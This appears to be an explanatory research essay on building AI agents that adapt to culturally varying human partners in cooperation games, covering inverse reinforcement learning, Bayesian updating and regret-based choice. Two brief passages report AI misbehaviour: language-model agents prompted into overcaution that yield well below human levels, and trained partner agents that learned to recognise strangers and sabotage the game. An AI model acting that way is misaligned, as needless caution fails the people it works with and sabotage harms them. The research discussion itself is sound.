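Testing every combination of rules in every society would be too expensive. Alsobay and colleagues used about 20 people for each of their 360 combinations, so repeating the whole experiment in 16 societies would take more than 110,000 people. They ran most combinations only once because, on a fixed budget, testing many combinations reveals more about how settings interact than repeating a few. Researchers could likewise treat society as one more setting and test a different selection of combinations in each. Twenty societies with 20 combinations each would need about 8,000 people, slightly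 more than the original experiment, though the estimates for any one society would be rough.

Each country or region needs at least two sites. With one site per country, a developer can't tell a national difference from a peculiarity of one university. Gächter and colleagues could compare differences within and between cultural regions only because every region contained at least two participant pools. The records also have to show who punished whom, in what order, and what the players could see. According to the 2019 review *Punishment*, punishment is less likely to make people cooperate if they see the other players' earnings instead of their contributions.

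No project will cover every town, age group and social class, so developers will always have to guess about some partners. Even with a small local sample, they can roughly estimate the transfer deterioration defined by Andrews and colleagues, and so how much refitting the model would help.

### Learning separate values for each group

With data from several groups, a developer could fit a separate model to each. A model that copies a group's actions helps only in situations like those recorded. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Nouri and colleagues used for the ultimatum game, instead infers what people value, so the agent can predict what someone with those values would do in a new situation.

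Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tried this with 300 people living in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. They changed *Overcooked* so that each cook had a separate kitchen and score. The participant's onions were close to the stove. The other cook, a computer program that participants took for another player, had to walk much further. It called for help whenever it passed a small bridge between the kitchens empty-handed. Participants could leave an onion for it on the bridge, but doing so took time away from their own soups, which earned 10 points each.

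In the first round, which lasted 60 seconds, Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered and White participants 0.14 (P < 0.001). Group membership accounted for only about 4% of the variation in sharing (calculated from the published test statistic), and the rest was among people within each group. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and Oliveira and colleagues mention gender as another influence on behaviour, so some of the difference may not be cultural.

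The researchers then cut the first-round recordings into 2,958 short sequences, each running from the moment a participant picked up an onion to the moment they put it down. A neural network took in 18 numbers describing the kitchen, such as the cook's position and whether the other cook was holding an onion, and produced one number, the reward for being in that state. Training alternated between two steps. An agent learned to collect as much of this reward as it could, and the researchers then compared how often it visited each state with how often people had. The reward for state $s$ changed in the direction of

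$$\mu_{\text{people}}(s)-\mu_{\text{agent}}(s)$$

where $\mu$ is the expected number of visits. The reward therefore rose for states that people visited more often than the agent did, and fell for states that they visited less often.

In the model of Latino participants, an onion in the other cook's hands was worth 27% as much as one in the cook's own pot, compared with 8% in the model of White participants.

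To test these values, Oliveira and colleagues rearranged the kitchen six times without retraining the models. In every layout, the value of sharing relative to cooking was higher in the Latino model than in the White model. They also applied the values to a new task. At each of 100 steps, an agent with a regular salary could keep its money or give one unit to a poorer agent. The agent with the Latino values donated more often.

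No people took part in either test. The donation result was also nearly inevitable, because the researchers changed "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource" by hand and reused the values 0.27 and 0.08. They caution that real Latino and White participants might not differ in the donation task as the agents did, citing an experiment in which Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently when the experimenter framed it as a local gift-giving tradition.

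In a University of Washington news release (2025), co-author Rajesh Rao suggests that a company could tune a model to a culture's values before deploying it there. To prepare an agent for antisocial punishment, the company would need recordings of a different game. In the study's game, a participant who doesn't care about the other cook and one who would enjoy harming them both share nothing, so the recordings can't be used to tell them apart. The model's 18 inputs also describe only the current state of the kitchen, so it could not represent revenge, no matter how many groups supplied data.

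The same experiment shows how quickly people respond to a partner. In the second round, participants moved to the kitchen with the distant onions, and half of them had a partner that gave them onions. When those participants returned to the better kitchen, they shared roughly twice as much as before, while participants who had received no help shared about the same amount. The difference between Latino and White participants was statistically significant only in the first round.

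### Updating on what partners do

An agent that learns from its partners' actions can correct a bad starting guess, whichever population the guess came from. Suppose there are two types of group. In a harsh group, someone punishes a high contributor in 30% of rounds, and in a mild group in 5%. If the agent's probability that its group is harsh is $p$, Bayes' rule says that one such punishment should change it to

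$$p'=\frac{0.30\,p}{0.30\,p+0.05\,(1-p)}$$

If the agent's data came mostly from mild groups, for example, it might start with a probability of 5%. That probability would rise to 24% after one punishment, 65% after two and 92% after three.

Those figures assume three punishments in a row. In a harsh group, high contributors go unpunished in 70% of rounds, and each round without punishment is weak evidence that the group is mild. Ten rounds in a harsh group would typically include three punishments and seven rounds without any, which would leave the agent only 57% confident that the group is harsh. If it had started at 20%, it would have finished at 86%. So the starting guess still matters after ten rounds, the length of the game in the sixteen-city experiment.

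If the starting probability is zero, the formula gives zero after any number of punishments. A model with no term for antisocial punishment in effect starts at zero, so the agent has to treat every case of it as a fluke.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes TALENTS, an agent that updates in much this way. Its designers recorded AI agents playing a harder version of *Overcooked*, used a neural network to sort their behaviour into types, and trained TALENTS with simulated partners of each type. During play, a model of each type predicts the partner's next action. TALENTS then shifts weight toward the types whose models predicted best and responds to the type with the most weight.

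After each update, it also spreads a small share $\alpha$ of the total weight equally over all $K$ types:

$$w_k'=(1-\alpha)\,w_k+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

No type's weight can then fall below $\alpha/K$. In the example with two types of group, a share of 2% would let even an agent that initially gave a harsh group zero probability learn from punishment. Its probability of a harsh group would be 1% after one punishment, 7% after two in a row, 30% after three and 72% after four.

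*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), an earlier paper on TALENTS, reports a test of the sharing step in which the simulated partner changed partway through the game. Without the step, the agent stayed committed to the original partner's type and its score dropped.

The designers also tested TALENTS with 119 people recruited online, each of whom played three four-minute rounds with different agents. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of two comparison agents, although TALENTS had never trained on human recordings. But the designers acknowledge that it can adapt only to partners who resemble those in its training data. Those partners were all *Overcooked* players with a shared score, so none of the types it learned pays to punish a generous partner, and keeping some weight on every known type does not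 help with a type that is missing.

Better predictions may also change an agent's behaviour less than hoped. In the simulated cooperation game in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), an agent that kept learning about a cooperative partner cooperated only slightly more than an agent with a fixed model. The weight the agent gave to its partner's payoff affected cooperation far more.

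### Choosing actions that work tolerably with several types

An agent can also look for an action that works tolerably well with any partners. The developer then has to define "tolerably well", and reasonable definitions can lead to opposite choices.

Suppose three partners contribute 10 tokens each, and the agent can contribute either 0 or 10. In a selective group, a free rider receives 4 deduction points and someone who gives 10 tokens receives none. In an indiscriminate group, a free rider receives 6 points and someone who gives 10 tokens receives 5. The usual payoff formula gives these earnings:

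| Agent's contribution | Selective group | Indiscriminate group | Lowest earnings | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| 10 | 26 | 11 | 11 | 3 |

An agent that wants the highest guaranteed earnings contributes nothing, because that guarantees it 14 tokens a round, while contributing 10 guarantees only 11. Compared with contributing 10, it earns 6 tokens less per round in a selective group and 3 more in an indiscriminate one. An agent that minimizes its largest regret, meaning how much more it would have earned in the same group by making the other choice, contributes 10 tokens. An agent that maximizes its expected earnings also contributes 10, unless it puts the chance of an indiscriminate group above two in three.

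*Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) found a similar split in a simulated team game. Guarding against the lowest payoff meant preparing for an opponent type against which no response could gain much, while guarding against the largest regret meant preparing for a type against which payoffs were higher and a poor response lost more. Regret seems the better guide for an agent that may be punished, since there is little point in planning around groups that will punish it whatever it does.

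Caution can put an AI agent at a disadvantage. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,456 encounters in which one of 96 participants controlled a car, another controlled a pedestrian, and both wanted to cross first. The researchers then had five language models take over from one of the players at 6,924 recorded moments. When the prompt told the models to put avoiding a collision ahead of crossing first, the estimated risk of a collision fell, but their chance of crossing first also fell, to well below the human level.

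The models did better with a different prompt, which described three features of successful human encounters: the outcome is clear early, one player yields while the other goes, and the player with the advantage usually goes first. With this prompt, three of the five models had a lower collision risk than people and were about as likely to cross first. But Yang and colleagues had to learn those features from recordings of people, so a developer using this method to avoid excessive caution would again have to decide whose behaviour to record.

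An agent that hedges between types of partner also needs a list of those types, which developers often generate artificially. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, each new simulated partner learns to score well with a copy of itself and badly with the partners already on the list. In early versions, some partners learned to recognize a stranger and sabotage the game. The researchers changed the training to prevent this because they wanted partners that act in good faith. That makes sense for a cooking game, but a developer preparing an agent for partners who may punish it would want to keep some hostile ones, and would need data on people to decide how common they should be.

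Adding more simulated partners won't fully solve the problem either. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) argues that they can never cover all human behaviour, and that training with a very wide range of them may produce an agent that copes with every partner without adapting to any of them.

### Whether a country label helps

An agent often knows its partners' country before it knows anything else about them. In the sixteen-city data, that information seems to add little once the agent has seen how its group plays. When Herrmann and colleagues predicted groups' later contributions from their first-round contributions and their punishment, adding the participant pool raised the share of variation explained only from 60% to 67%.

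This comparison probably understates how useful a label is at the start of a game, when the agent has not yet seen any punishment. The punishment measures also overlap with the label, because the pools differed so much in antisocial punishment. With the pool included, the coefficient on antisocial punishment shrank from −2.25 to −1.26, which suggests that much of the original relation came from differences between cities. Researchers could run a fairer test on the same public data by predicting punishment from first-round contributions alone and then checking how much the pool adds.

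Pools that contributed less in the first round later spent more on antisocial punishment (a correlation of −0.78). An agent could therefore raise its estimate of the risk of such punishment when its partners start low, without knowing where they live. But that correlation is between averages of 40 or more students. Three partners are a much noisier sample, so low first contributions from three students in Boston may mean nothing.

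Using a label could improve the agent's starting guess, which it may not have time to correct in a short game. But the label describes a population, not the individual the agent is playing with. In the *Overcooked* study, knowing whether someone was White or Latino would have done little to help the agent predict how much that person would share. An agent that used labels would also be more guarded with a student in Athens who has never punished a contributor than with an otherwise identical student in Boston, and the Athens student would earn less because of it.

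A wrong label can also be hard to correct. An agent that expects people to punish generosity will contribute little, so it won't find out how they treat a generous partner. They may respond to its low contributions by punishing it or by giving less themselves, and the agent could easily mistake either response for confirmation of the label.

Starting everywhere with the same moderately high guess would often be better. If an agent starts at 20% in a mild group, five quiet rounds bring the guess down to about 5%. The agent would be slightly cautious with people in Boston for a few rounds and ready to learn from play with people in Athens, without treating anyone differently because of their nationality. A developer who uses a label should at least keep the starting guess well away from 0% and 100%, so that a few rounds of play can overturn it.

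Labels could help most in single-round games, where the agent has no time to learn. But a label based on the sixteen-city results would have failed in Weber and colleagues' single-round game, where Turkish students hardly punished contributors.
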